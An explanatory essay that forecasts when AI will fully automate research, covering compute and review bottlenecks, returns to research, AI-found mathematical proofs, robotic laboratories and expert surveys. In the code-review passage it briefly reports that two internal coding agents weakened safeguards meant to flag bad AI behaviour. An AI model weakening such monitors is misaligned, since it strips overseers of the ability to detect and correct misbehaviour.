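Computing power is the most widely discussed bottleneck. Agents can propose and program as many experiments as a company likes, but each one needs chips to run on. OpenAI's researchers seem to feel this limit, since they valued 30% of their computing power about as highly as 40% of their colleagues.

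How serious the shortage becomes depends on how large experiments have to be. If frontier training runs grow tenfold and tests must grow tenfold to stay reliable, a company with the same number of chips can run only a tenth as many tests, however many agents it has to design them. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that software improvements alone could not cause an intelligence explosion under those conditions. More efficient algorithms would not solve the problem by themselves, because they would reduce the compute needed for tests and full training runs in the same proportion. But researchers can already make some predictions about large models from very small ones, and they may get better at it with more research. Nobody outside the companies knows whether tests mostly have to grow with training runs or can mostly stay small.

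METR's findings suggest that computing power was not yet tightly limiting progress in 2026, at least at Anthropic. Progress sped up without a matching speed-up in the growth of training compute, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, full automation may take longer than that.

Training runs impose a delay that extra researchers can't remove. If a new generation of models takes three months to prepare and three months to train, making the preparation ten times as fast shortens the cycle from 6 months to 3.3, so the whole cycle is only about 1.8 times as fast. Companies can avoid some of this delay by improving a model repeatedly after its main training, or by finding ways to reach the same ability with less training. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how much either method can help.

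People at Anthropic already have trouble keeping up with its AI agents, and The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck there. If engineers merge eight times as much code and spend the same time reviewing it, each line gets an eighth of the attention. AI can do some of the reviewing, but when Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on past changes, the tool would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. People had missed those bugs, so this is a hard test. Human and AI review together are better than human review alone, but the result doesn't yet justify removing human reviewers. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. A company that relies on agents to check other agents has to allow for that risk, and more human checking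 will slow it down somewhat.

### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Even with plenty of chips and reviewers, progress may slow because researchers find the easy improvements first. Computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed much more research labour over time to sustain the same rate of progress. Economists describe this with a quantity called the returns to research effort, or r. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour, including work by AI. In the model that Chan and colleagues use, ignoring limits on computing power and data,

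growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

Here λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. The returns to research effort are r = λ/β.

Once AI does all the research, labour grows in proportion to the quality of the software, because better software means more or better AI researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β). If r is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and if r is below 1, progress slows even though humans are no longer a bottleneck.

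Ho and Whitfill estimate that r is between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, and Chan and colleagues rely on these estimates. Averaging across the areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling after full automation takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast within about 17 months.

That result depends on r, which nobody knows well. The 90% intervals for r in the three areas start at 0.73, 0.38 and 1.07, so two of them include values at which progress would slow down. If r is 0.7 and β stays the same, each doubling takes about 23% longer than the last. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. That would make the estimates of r too high. But most estimates leave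 out improvements made after a model's main training, which could make them too low.

The 17-month calculation starts on the day AI takes over all the research, so it can't show when that day will come, but the same equation is useful for the period before it. To keep progress steady, research labour has to increase by a factor of 2^(1/r) every time software quality doubles. At the average estimate for r, each doubling requires 65% more labour. At r = 1 it requires twice as much labour, and at r = 0.7 about 2.7 times as much. A one-off boost from AI therefore wears off as the remaining improvements get harder, and companies have to keep adding people or better agents to maintain their speed. Forecasters who expect today's doubled pace to last assume that AI's contribution will keep growing.

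Chan and colleagues think that the gains from AI are not yet large enough for progress to keep accelerating by itself, but that newer systems are probably getting close. If they are right, companies may soon be able to maintain the pace without adding staff and computing power.

### What pauses do to the date

Companies can also slow down on purpose, but a short pause has little effect on a forecast that spans years. OpenAI's two-week pause after the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 affected only one type of training. Even if all its research had stopped for those two weeks, a 24-month wait would have grown by only about 2%. The actual delay was probably shorter, because researchers could work on something else. If other work made up for 85% of the loss, as it did for computing power when OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra the following month, the pause set research back by about two days. The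 delay may have been somewhat longer, since the most capable models are presumably the most useful to study.

Permanent changes can have a larger cumulative effect. OpenAI's contributions classified as safety and alignment work, measured in workweeks, grew by 77% between January and September, partly because staff moved there from other work after the Hugging Face incident. Some of those people would otherwise have been making models more capable, although safety research can also make agents reliable enough to run research unsupervised.

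A rule that applied to every new model would have a larger effect. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require independent evaluators to test AI systems before companies use them internally. Suppose full automation is four model generations away, and each generation has to wait two months for such a test. If the research would otherwise take 12 months at the doubled pace, the tests would extend it to 20 months, cancelling two thirds of the 12 months that AI's help had saved. The delay would be shorter if the company kept making progress with its older models during the tests. If only one company or country had to follow the rule, the first fully automated research might happen elsewhere at almost the same time.

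### Which data would settle it

The companies have good records of how much AI they use, but it's harder to find out what would have happened without it. To test this, a company could run a three-month experiment, randomly assigning each research team either the newest agents or year-old ones, and either its usual computing power or half of it. Staff who didn't know each team's assignment would judge the results by whether they would build on them. If the new agents helped a lot at full computing power but hardly at all at half, computing power would be the limit, and better agents would bring the date forward only as fast as companies could add chips. If the agents helped equally at both levels, forecasts of continued acceleration would be much more credible. The experiment would be expensive, because some teams would have to work without tools that the median OpenAI researcher would give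 up 40% of the team's staff to keep.

Ordinary accounting data would be cheaper to collect. Chan and colleagues ask companies to report how they divide R&D spending among people, computing for experiments and computing for AI agents, which would allow better estimates of r. They had already proposed tracking capital's share of R&D spending, since it should rise as AI replaces human labour. OpenAI has twice proposed that AI companies publish indicators of self-improvement, but in November it set no date for its own next update. Anthropic's worry about helping competitors is a reasonable objection to publishing everything at once, but a weaker one to showing the data to independent auditors or publishing it a year later.

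Repeating METR's assessment every six months with the same method would be especially useful. If Anthropic's pace of improvement stays near 1.9 times the old rate, trends measured since late 2025 already include AI's help, and forecasters have no reason to move their dates earlier to account for that help. If the pace rises to three times the old rate and stays there, the remaining wait calculated from those trends would shrink by more than a third.

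## Why the answer differs between mathematics, computing and laboratory science

Most of the evidence so far comes from AI R&D. Other fields will probably reach full automation at different times, largely because they differ in how quickly someone can check a result, whether the experiments run on a computer, and who sets the question. In autumn 2026 AI solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, but people had posed them. Laboratory robots have chosen and run some of their own experiments since 2009, but only on narrow questions, and the experiments can go no faster than the cells grow.

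| Field | Time to check a result | Are the experiments digital? | Who sets the question now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and theoretical computer science | Short for a formal proof, weeks or months for people to understand it | There are usually none | People, often from well-known open problems |
| AI R&D | Hours for small experiments, months for frontier training runs | Yes | People, though agents choose many of the steps |
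| Chemistry and materials | Hours to days per sample | No, but robots can do much of the work | People, though algorithms choose the samples |
| Cell biology | Days to weeks | No, and robots do only part of the work | People, though AI may choose the gene or drug |
| Clinical trials and field studies | Months to years | No | People |

### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a group of on-off switches can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves three switches. Trying every setting of n switches takes 2^n attempts. Better algorithms had cut this to about 1.3^n, which still grows exponentially. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that, for some fixed δ > 0, every algorithm needs at least 2^(δn) steps on the hardest cases. More than 800 papers assume this hypothesis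 or a stronger one, by Anthropic's count.

The hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time is

2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

where the O stands for an unknown constant. The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any δ. But it shrinks extremely slowly. If the constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the new algorithm would be no better than trying every setting at 65,536 switches. The exponent would fall to n/2 only at 2^256 switches, a number with 78 digits, and the older algorithms would still be faster there. Nobody could check this result by running the algorithm and timing it, so everything depends on the proof.

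An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with 14 million output tokens, or very roughly ten million words, and "no human input". Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. But two people had posed the question 27 years earlier, and an OpenAI model refuted the same hypothesis on the same day. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that five weeks later the two companies released proofs of another famous conjecture, VP≠VNP, within hours of each other. Two mathematicians free to study anything would rarely pick the same question at the same time, so the most likely explanation is that both companies were working through the same well-known problems.

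Software did most of the checking. Anthropic's models wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a program confirm that each step follows from the previous ones. Lean can't confirm that the formal theorem matches the one in the paper. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), other copies of the same models made that comparison. A volunteer, Totó Busnello, later read both companies' formal statements by hand. The proofs concern a theoretical kind of machine, and another volunteer, Carlos Toledo, used Claude-based tools to connect them to ordinary computers.

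This takes people little work compared with finding or checking the proof, because the formal statement is short. Understanding the proof takes far longer. A team at OpenAI spent ten days rewriting the first version of its paper, which was "completely unreadable". Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are examining that paper and have proposed a virtual meeting on it before the end of 2026.

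### A linear-time algorithm for spanning trees

The second result involved people more closely. A minimum spanning tree connects every point in a network using the set of links with the smallest total weight, where a link's weight could be the length of cable between two towns. An algorithm has to look at each of the m possible links at least once, so its running time must be at least proportional to m. In 1995 Karger, Klein and Tarjan achieved this running time on average with an algorithm that makes random choices. The record without randomness, set by Chazelle in 2000, was m multiplied by a function that grows so slowly that it never exceeds about 4 in practice. *Minimum Spanning Tree*, an entry in an online list of open problems, still gave that record in August 2026.

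In *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) removed the extra factor. Aaronson reports that they credited the main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. They understood the work well enough to improve it as well as check it.

The result also showed how fast an older algorithm runs. In 2002 Pettie and Ramachandran published an algorithm and proved it was as fast as any of its kind could be, but they didn't know how fast that was. Since a linear-time algorithm now exists, theirs must also run in linear time. Part of the value of solving a problem comes from someone noticing consequences like this.

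In both cases people posed the problem and AI found the idea, but the checking differed. If machines could not check proofs, the speed of mathematical research would soon depend on how many experts were free to read them. Machine checking lets AI build on a proof that no person has understood.

### Solving a problem is only part of the cycle

On 6 October OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that the company had tried its model on about 4,000 problems and solved roughly one in ten, and that each solved problem took about three hours of heavy computing. One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately.

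The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on that conjecture since about 2009. After the release, she spent almost all her time for several weeks trying to understand the proof with colleagues and GPT-6 Astra, and she gave two talks explaining it at the end of October. Three weeks at 40 hours a week would be 120 hours, 40 times the model's average. If each of the 372 results took one expert that long, understanding them all would take more than 20 years of work. Experts can divide the work, but they can't keep up for long if releases of this size become common.

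A few weeks before the release, 25 Fields Medallists argued that conceptual understanding matters more than solutions. In their declaration, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can solve major problems but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. When a person solves a famous problem, the solution usually brings new methods, which others discuss, simplify and eventually put into textbooks. The medallists worry that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could damage this process, and that students will lose the training that teaches them to ask new questions.

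Their argument contains two claims that affect a forecast differently. One is that mathematics exists so that people can understand it. If so, no system can complete the work without human readers, however capable it is. The other is that mathematicians find the next good question by understanding a solution. This directly concerns the research cycle, which has to end in a result that shapes the next question. A list of 372 answers to questions that people wrote down years ago doesn't show that AI can get from a result to the next question.

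*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), published by Proofs and Prompts, challenges both claims. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand, and that what counts as understanding has changed before. He sees building on machine-checked proofs as an extension of this practice. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, agrees that understanding is the goal, but doubts that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems and then get no further. He also finds it odd to blame machines for producing papers efficiently when universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number they produce.

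Doğan's doubt seems reasonable, given how fast AI has improved. In summer 2026 an Anthropic employee asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859 about the pattern of prime numbers. Claude failed, but Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude improved a longstanding bound on a related problem along the way. By late November Anthropic had a proof of a more general form of the hypothesis. The failed attempt is in some ways more relevant to research cycles than the later proof, because it produced a worthwhile result that nobody had asked for, although Claude needed what Anthropic calls "some encouraging prompts" to treat the finding as correct.

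People also do more than name the problem to be solved. When an AI system settled an open question from 2016 about quantum games, its proof started where Henry Yuen's earlier paper had stopped, as Yuen recounts in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. And when OpenAI showed that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that the company had taken up the problem after learning which method he and a colleague were using on a related one. OpenAI denied this, Scientific American reports. Whether or not the allegation is true, knowing that a problem has become solvable is valuable research judgement, and an account of who did the work could easily omit it.

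AI might learn to ask good mathematical questions, because part of a question's value could be measured quickly even if the rest takes decades to appear. OpenAI's model failed on roughly 3,600 of the problems it tried. Suppose an AI proposed a new concept and proved some theorems about it, and OpenAI's model could then solve another 100 of those problems in the same three hours each. That would show within days that the concept was useful. This measure would favour concepts that help with old problems over ones that open up new subjects, so it would miss some of the best questions. Developers could still use it to train AI, and laboratory science rarely offers such a cheap measure to train on.

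AI R&D needs original questions less than mathematics does, as Patel argues, but its answers usually take longer to check.

### From Adam to AI-directed laboratories

In laboratory science, autonomous loops came long before today's language models. *The Automation of Science*, published by Ross King and colleagues in 2009, described a robot called Adam that studied yeast. Biologists knew that yeast carries out certain chemical reactions, but not which genes produce the enzymes responsible. Adam used a logical model of yeast metabolism and a database of genes from other organisms to guess which gene was involved. It then chose yeast strains that lacked the gene, grew them with and without particular nutrients, measured their growth, and tested whether the differences fitted its guess.

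Adam could start more than 1,000 of these growth experiments a day, and each took up to five days. It tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and found evidence for 12 hypotheses that were new to it. King's team confirmed some of its conclusions by hand. During a run, people only had to restock supplies and remove waste. But they had chosen the problem, built the metabolic model and defined what form a hypothesis could take, so Adam could not have studied anything else.

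Later laboratories handled more complicated physical work. In *A mobile robotic chemist*, from 2020, Benjamin Burger and colleagues had a robot move around an ordinary laboratory in Liverpool, mixing ingredients for catalysts that use light to produce hydrogen from water. An algorithm used the results so far to choose the next batch. The robot ran 688 experiments in eight days and found a mixture six times as active as the ones it started with.

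The A-Lab at Berkeley shows what can go wrong when the checking is weak. In 2023 Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported that it had made 41 of 58 predicted materials in 17 days. Software chose a recipe, robots mixed and heated the powders, and a program identified the product from its X-ray pattern. If the recipe failed, the software tried another. Other chemists, including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials, and that about two thirds of its successes were probably disordered versions of known compounds. The robots had done the physical work well, but the results were misinterpreted, as they were by many of the agents that wrote machine-learning papers.

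Language models have widened the range of goals such a loop can take on. In 2025 the nonprofit FutureHouse presented Robin, a group of AI agents that read the literature, propose experiments and analyse the data. People asked it for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, and proposed drugs to test. After the first round it proposed an experiment on how the best drug worked, then used the results to choose more candidates. One of them, ripasudil, a glaucoma drug already prescribed in Japan, did better than the best drug from the first round. Scientists did all the lab work. The evidence came from cells in a dish, so nobody yet knew whether the drug would help patients.

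In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment in which GPT-5 designed mixtures for making proteins outside living cells. Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested the mixtures and returned the data, which GPT-5 used to design the next round. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of making one test protein by about 40% compared with the previous best method.

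| System | Size of the run | Result | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 20 hypotheses, up to five days per experiment | 12 new gene functions supported | Set the problem, built the model of yeast, restocked, confirmed results |
| Mobile robotic chemist | 688 experiments in eight days | Catalyst six times as active | Chose the ingredients and the measure of success |
| A-Lab | 58 target materials in 17 days | 41 reported successes, which critics disputed | Supplied the targets and re-examined the products |
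| Robin | Two rounds of drug tests, with one follow-up on mechanism | A candidate drug for an eye disease | Chose the disease and did the bench work |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | Six rounds, more than 36,000 mixtures | Protein 40% cheaper to make | Chose the goal, prepared reagents, improved protocols |

The numbers in the second column measure different things. Ginkgo's laboratory tested many more mixtures than Adam tested hypotheses, but the model could learn from the results only six times, once after each round. The number of rounds in which a system changed its approach is a better indicator of autonomy than the number of samples.

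None of these systems ran a complete research cycle, because people chose the question every time. Adam also shows that a successful demonstration may not lead to wide use. It ran a loop of hypotheses and experiments on its own in 2009, but 17 years later most biologists still do experiments by hand. Its methods worked for one kind of question about yeast, and applying them elsewhere would have needed new equipment and another hand-built model. Language models remove much of the need to build a model by hand, but they do less to reduce the need for new equipment.

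Full automation rules out human direction but not human labour. A technician who follows an AI's instructions exactly isn't directing the research, just as a courier who delivers the samples isn't. On that reading, AI could fully automate some biology before robots can do the bench work. In practice, though, technicians often notice and correct problems, such as unhealthy cells or a protocol step that can't work as written. If the experiment would fail without those corrections, people are still supplying some of the judgement.

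### The date of autonomy and the length of a cycle

Forecasts often confuse when AI will be able to run research cycles alone with how long each cycle will take. If an experiment needs two weeks of thinking and then ten weeks of laboratory work, AI that does the thinking instantly cuts the cycle from 12 weeks to ten. That makes it only 1.2 times as fast, as Amdahl's law implies. If AI also chose the question and interpreted the result, and robots did the laboratory work, the field would be fully automated but almost as slow as before.

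In mathematics in late 2026, by contrast, AI can find in hours a proof that people had sought for decades, but people still mostly choose what to prove. The size of a speed-up is therefore poor evidence of how close AI is to doing research on its own.

Suppose mathematics and ecology both reached full automation at the start of 2030, and a research cycle took one week in mathematics and one year in ecology. The mathematical system could finish ten cycles by that spring, but the ecological system would need until 2040. Someone who judged by discoveries alone might conclude that ecology had not been automated at all.

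Clinical trials are an extreme case. Suppose a team needs six months for design and analysis, a year to recruit patients and three years to follow them. An AI that did the design and analysis instantly would shorten the trial from four and a half years to four. Field studies may gain even less. An ecologist who studies nesting birds can usually plan next spring's work during the winter, so faster planning saves no time unless slow planning was making the team miss a season.

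Better thinking can help more than faster thinking. If good choices reduced the number of 12-week cycles needed to answer a question from ten to five, and instant thinking shortened each cycle to 10 weeks, the whole project would take 50 weeks instead of 120. AI could also test several hypotheses at once, or find an early sign that predicts the final outcome. Doctors already use such signs when they measure whether a tumour shrinks before they know whether patients live longer. The time saved depends on how well the early sign predicts the outcome, and checking that requires some long trials.

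Long cycles can also delay autonomy itself, because it takes time to show that a system is reliable. To be 95% confident that an AI fails in fewer than 5% of its cycles, one would need to see about 59 successes in a row:

0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

Running all 59 ten-week cycles one after another would take more than 11 years, but laboratories could run 20 at a time and finish in 30 weeks. If each cycle were a four-year clinical trial, running all 59 at once would still take four years, and the AI would probably be obsolete by the end. Slow trials also limit training, since a model can learn from millions of attempts at a proof but from very few finished trials. Developers may therefore have to rely on evidence from faster fields, and it is uncertain how well reliability in one field carries over to another.

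In trials with patients, autonomy also depends on law and ethics. Patients have to consent, doctors are responsible for their care, and regulators decide whether the evidence is good enough. AI could design and interpret the trial without taking over any of these roles. But if the law requires a person to approve each change of plan, and that person really exercises judgement, the research isn't fully automated, however capable the AI is.

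### Which fields are likely to come first

AI will probably run entire research cycles first in mathematics and theoretical computer science, because it can already find and check major results there and needs no equipment. The main remaining step is choosing questions. AI R&D should follow soon after, with slower and less reliable checks putting it second. It might come first, though, since companies have much more reason to automate it and can use improvements in their models to judge what is worth studying. The parts of other sciences that people do on computers, such as analysing genomes or existing astronomical data, should come next, because an AI can complete a cycle there without waiting for new measurements.

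Chemistry and materials science are likely to be the first laboratory fields where AI runs entire research cycles, because samples are small, robots can handle many of them and results often arrive within a day. Cell biology should take longer, since living material varies more and experiments fail for reasons that are hard to trace. Clinical trials and field studies will probably come last. Some questions within each field are much easier than others, so routine catalyst screening could be autonomous long before research on why catalysts work.

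Mathematicians could also choose to reserve part of their field for people. The advisory group that OpenAI consulted about its October release insists that mathematicians must be able to formulate their own questions. A company could still run autonomous mathematics research alongside them, but most mathematicians might not let AI do the whole cycle until long after it is able to.

Simulation is the strongest reason to doubt that laboratory science will come last. If a computer could predict an experiment's result accurately, AI could run most of the cycle digitally and use the laboratory only for a final check. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict in minutes many protein structures that used to take months or years to determine in the laboratory. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that biologists had measured over half a century, and few other parts of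 biology have a comparable collection. Simulators are also least reliable for conditions unlike their training data, and new research often involves such conditions.

Cheap, capable robots would help in another way, by reducing the wait for technicians and equipment. If that wait takes up six of the ten weeks in the laboratory, and cell growth the other four, enough robots could cut the cycle from 12 weeks to four. They could also produce the data that simulators lack. If AI R&D is among the first fields to be automated, the resulting AI might design better simulators and robots, and the later fields could be automated in much quicker succession than present methods suggest. Some research would still have to wait for patients or breeding seasons.

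## Surveys, starting estimates and the record of past forecasts

Predicting a date from evidence about today's AI takes a good deal of judgement. One way to check that judgement is to ask many experts when they expect AI to take over research. Another is to ignore the recent evidence and estimate the chance of success only from how long people have been trying. Forecasters have used both methods for years, so some of their answers can be compared with what happened.

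### What AI researchers expected in 2023

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) ran the largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they wrote to about 18,500 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. They mainly asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. They also asked when machines could fully take over every occupation, and the combined forecast for that was a 50% chance by 2116.

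Both events are much broader than research. The survey also covered 39 narrower tasks, with about 250 people estimating each. They estimated that AI was 12 years away from being able to replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper, and 19 years away (2042) from being able to research and write one. Their estimates were 22 years for proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish, and 27 years for solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem.

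AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in three years, when survey respondents had expected it to take 27. In late 2026 it still can't reliably produce a good machine-learning paper, which they had expected eight years before the solution. Experts seem to have judged tasks by how hard people find them, when it mattered more whether a computer could check the answer.

These dates are outdated in any case, because the answers are three years old. In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still described the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development. That preference isn't a forecast, though it could affect the date if governments act on it.

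Earlier surveys give some idea of how stable such answers are. In 2016, 352 researchers answered almost the same main question, and their 50% date was 2061. That date had barely changed by the 2022 survey, which gave 2060, but in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it was 2047. Yet for the 32 specific tasks included in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the dates moved only one year earlier on average. If researchers had based the overall date on their expectations about particular tasks, it should not have moved by 13 years.

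*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that again questioned some of the 2016 respondents. Their combined forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076, although the group was so small that the change could be due to chance.

### How the wording changes the date

Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success, and the other half for the chance of success within 10, 20 and 40 years. The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away for people who named years and 34 years away for people who gave probabilities, although a person with settled beliefs would give the same forecast either way.

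Earlier surveys had found the same effect. One possible reason is that asking for the chance "within 40 years" makes 40 years seem like a normal wait, while asking for the year with a 10% chance makes people think of ways it could happen soon. Nobody knows which version of the question gets more accurate answers. Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight, so the 2047 date combines the answers of two groups that differed by a factor of two.

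The gap between 2047, the date for tasks, and 2116, the date for occupations, is even stranger. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply should be able to take over every occupation at about the same time. But in every survey that asked about both, the date for occupations was more than 60 years later. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 forecast of 122 years for occupations.

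Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but the questions differed in several ways. People who answered about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who answered about occupations had first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers could be automated, and had then named a job that would be among the last that could be automated. The jobs they named most often were in computing and mathematics, followed by science. Thinking of particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. Some may also have pictured employers replacing staff, even though they were asked to consider only whether this was feasible.

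The averaging method may widen the gap. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, counting "never" as 100 million years. If 40% of respondents gave almost no chance within a century, the rest would have to be 83% sure on average before the overall average reached 50%. A late 50% date can therefore mean that a large minority doubts the event will ever happen.

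Survey answers also depend on how people are asked to express a probability. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) cites a 2023 survey on human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, but one in 15 million when they gave odds of "1 in X" and saw examples of other unlikely events. Extinction is a harder subject than automation, so this is probably an extreme case. Still, a difference of ten or twenty years between two surveys may come entirely from differences in the questions. Changes over time in the answers to one question are better evidence, as long as the same kind of people answer it.

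### Newer panels and forecasting platforms

The best recent source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. Its members include AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, which suggests they took the work seriously.

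The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts made in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

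The 2050 date is conditional on the event happening, so it corresponds to G(t) in the formula F(t) = p · G(t). With p at 80%, the overall chance F(t) reaches 50% only when G(t) reaches 62.5%, around 2057. This figure is rough because it combines medians from different questions.

The panel defines AGI as AI that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. As with other definitions of AGI, AI R&D could be fully automated before this one is met. But an AI could also meet it while people still did the last 10% of a scientist's tasks, which might include choosing the research question.

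In the same survey, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. When the survey opened, the 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, so eight hours was 2.4 doublings away. That would take about ten months at four months per doubling. At the older rate of seven months, AI would still get there by autumn 2027. Either the experts expected a sharp slowdown or they didn't do this calculation. Before the survey closed, METR reported a time horizon of just over three hours for Claude Mythos Preview, close to what the median expert had predicted for the end of the year.

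A smaller study by the institute, a pilot survey with METR, has had more influence on governments. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite it in the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide. Participants estimated the chance that AI progress would at least triple in speed, meaning that "effective compute" would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power.

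The superforecasters' estimates rose from 8% to 18% if AI did better than people on month-long research projects, while the experts' estimates barely moved from 20%. Bengio and colleagues report the rise to 18% without mentioning that it applied only to the superforecasters or that only 18 people took part. A tripling of speed also isn't the same as full automation, since either could happen without the other.

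The *International AI Safety Report* describes four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. All four are described as plausible, but none is given a probability. If progress continues, AI does many month-long professional tasks in 2030 with high-level directions from people. If METR's trend held, AI would do month-long software tasks two or three years sooner, but with only a 50% success rate.

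Forecasting platforms combine predictions from anyone who wants to take part, and update them continuously. In 2020, the median date on Metaculus for the first general AI system was about 2070, according to Sarma and colleagues. In February 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a median of April 2030. By early 2026 the median was about 2033, and a copy that Longterm Wiki saved in March shows September 2032.

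Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* requires a single system to meet several criteria, including reliably passing a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose it as an AI. Other criteria involve robotics, so an AI that ran all of AI R&D might fail them. A system that met every criterion might still be poor at choosing research questions.

The forecasting question closest to full automation is Manifold's *When will a Google AI system achieve an "Autonomy level 1" Machine Learning R&D risk level?* It resolves when Google reports a system that can "fully automate the AI R&D pipeline at a competitive cost", compared with people who use AI tools. This definition is demanding because those people get faster as the tools improve. Google could also change its framework before any system meets the definition.

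| Who answered | Event | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| AI researchers, 2022 | Same | 2060 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Same | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2116 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AGI at non-physical work, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | A general AI system that passes a set of tests | September 2032 |

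People who follow AI most closely tend to give earlier dates, but they change them often. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracked forecasters who had published at least two dates. Several moved their dates later during 2025, but everyone who changed theirs between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. In November, the AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their date for a superhuman AI researcher earlier, to 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

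It's good to revise a forecast when the evidence changes, but as FutureSearch points out, forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Someone who expects to move their date earlier after seeing next year's models already has a reason to move it earlier now.

### A starting estimate from 70 years of failure

A prior is the probability someone assigns before considering the specific evidence at hand. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a simple rule for setting one. It assumes that every year has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first attempt all values of that chance from 0% to 100% are equally likely. After n years of failure, the rule gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of success in the next year.

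AI research got its name at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by 2026 it had failed to automate research for 70 years. Laplace's rule gives 1/72, or 1.4%, for the next year. For ten more years of failure, the yearly chances of failure multiply:

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

The chance of success within ten years is therefore 1 − 71/81, or about 12%. Counting months instead of years gives almost the same answer.

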